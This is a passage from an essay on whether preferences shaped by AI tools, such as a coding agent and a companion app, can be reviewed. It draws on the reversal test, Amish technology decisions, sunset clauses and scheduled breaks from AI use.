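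Ines and Callum are both closest to the third. She wanted to build more software and he wanted company, but neither set out to acquire their present tastes. Whether they can stop depends on what "can" means. If it means only that nobody prevents them, both can. If it means that they would stop given a good reason, as Pettit's virtual control requires, the test depends on a disposition that the AI may have weakened. Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change is still a useful warning against too much caution. An app that avoided every subject that might change Callum could also keep him from becoming less shy.

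### Preferring whatever is already there

Some people may keep using AI simply because they already do. Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about proposals to enhance human intelligence. If people think that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad, they need to explain why its present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer that level merely because it is the present one. *Reversal test* quotes the reasoning behind this suspicion, which is that when a quantity could take many values and only a few are best, it would be surprising if the actual value happened to be one of them.

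Ines lets the agent write 90% of her code and thinks that both 70% and 100% would be worse. She has a good explanation, which is that she adjusts the share every day and has probably found what suits her. Callum can say the same about his three hours with the app each evening. Both pass the test, and they might still pass if they had no bias towards the status quo. The test can catch people who cling to what they have, but it misses those whose tastes have changed so much that they would choose the same thing afresh.

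The test also applies to AI's critics. Someone who thinks programmers relied on software to about the right degree in 2019, and that more or less would be worse, has to explain what was special about 2019. Slides published by the National Academies list four replies, based on evolutionary adaptation, transition costs, risk, and ethical views that judge outcomes only by whether they are good or bad for particular people. Ines could reasonably give the second reply, since she would lose months relearning old habits. But that is only a reason for her not to go back now, and it gives someone who has never used an agent no reason to start.

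### A community that reviews its technology

The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America, decide together which technologies to accept. Each church district makes its own rules. A district has roughly sixteen to twenty households, according to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Bishops can influence the pace of change but cannot decide for the church. Twice a year, before communion, members review the district's Ordnung, or church order, including its rules on owning and using technology.

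Many Amish decisions about technology are compromises. Front Porch Republic's *Steel-Manning the Amish* summarises the view of Donald Kraybill, a scholar of Amish life, that the Amish accept some things, reject others and bargain over the rest. They may let members pay for a ride in a car but not own one, or have a telephone at work but not at home. Michigan Public (2013) reported on a company that sells Amish customers computers advertised as having no internet, video or music.

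The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement that reconsidered mobile phones after many members had adopted them. About 100 building crews left the settlement each day and needed to stay in touch, but several ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones. They feared that private text messages could help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would tempt users online. The settlement developed a substitute, a landline phone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. Crews could then make calls on the road without having internet access. The substitute made mobile phones easier to give up, which ministers could not have done by persuasion alone.

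However, Amish people do not refuse technology from a neutral starting point. A writer in a piece published by Baylor University (2024) recalls growing up with a telephone in the kitchen, while a friend's Old Order home had neither a telephone nor a radio. The difference went back to a church split in 1895, decades before the writer was born. Another Baylor passage says the Ordnung is meant to "free individuals from choice", and that the congregation decides on exceptions together.

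A preference is not defective merely because someone's surroundings shaped it. If it were, we would have to dismiss the Amish wish to live without phones as well as Callum's wish for his app, and few people would dismiss the Amish wish on that ground. Unlike Callum, the Amish have regular occasions to raise doubts with other people. But members who break the rules risk church discipline, and some may keep their doubts to themselves.

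People outside such communities can borrow the practice, though probably with less success. Cramer (2021), in *Digital Discernment*, tried something similar with his own use of social media. He concluded that people need to keep doing it together as circumstances change.

### Procedures that keep the choice alive

An Amish district can review a technology without first establishing what its members truly want. Firms, governments and app developers could review AI-driven changes in the same way, by regularly giving people the choice to undo them in conditions where people might notice a reason to change their minds.

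Permission to use an AI system could lapse unless someone renews it. Legislatures already use sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless they vote to extend it. Such limits are most useful when inattention keeps a change in place. Suppose that when a council has good reason to drop its AI system, there is a 10% chance that anyone puts the question on the agenda and, if someone does, a 20% chance that councillors vote to drop it. The system would end in only 2% of such cases. If permission lapsed each year and councillors had to vote on renewal, the system would end in 20% of them. But if councillors would vote to drop it only 2% of the time whenever they were asked, requiring a vote would make no difference.

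There seems to be no trial of AI permissions that lapse unless renewed, but the effect of defaults on Meta's like counts suggests that lapsing would matter. Renewal should be rare, perhaps once a year, so that it does not wear people out as the resetting feeds did in the Netherlands. Whoever wants to keep the system should have to do the work of renewing it. In Poland, the ministry would have had to justify another year of profiling, instead of counsellors having to justify each exception.

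Scheduled periods without the system would give people a recent comparison, and the evidence for this approach is better. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break from AI left people slightly less lonely, and the four-day break in Korea helped some participants see which skills they wanted to keep. Kanwal and Tran cite a similar experiment before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing.

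A break does not return people to how they were before, though. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system. After the researchers took the system away, these people still made more errors than people who had never used it. Breaks also need to last long enough for people to get over the first irritation. If Ines spent one day a year without her agent, she would learn only that she missed it. She would learn more from working without it for two weeks on a project she cared about, and if she then went back to the agent, her preference would deserve more weight than it does now.

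Callum's break would need to include time with other people, because a single conversation with a stranger made some of Shi and colleagues' participants more willing to choose human company. Two weeks alone in his flat would only test whether he prefers the app to no company.

Reviews could also include people who do not use the system. They may see drawbacks that its users have stopped noticing or that affect other people. American students who did not use TikTok were keener on a campus-wide break from it than those who did. In Poland, outsiders rather than the staff who used the profiling program brought it to an end. Neither example shows that panels of users and non-users make better decisions about AI, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

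Non-users are biased too. They may dislike a technology because they have never tried it, and they lose nothing if a panel takes it away from others, just as adult voters lost nothing when Australia barred children from social media. A panel on companion apps should therefore include current users, people who have never wanted one and, above all, people who have stopped. Former users know what life is like with and without the apps, and they no longer have a habit to defend. They are probably easy to find, since many Character.AI users reported quitting within about a year.
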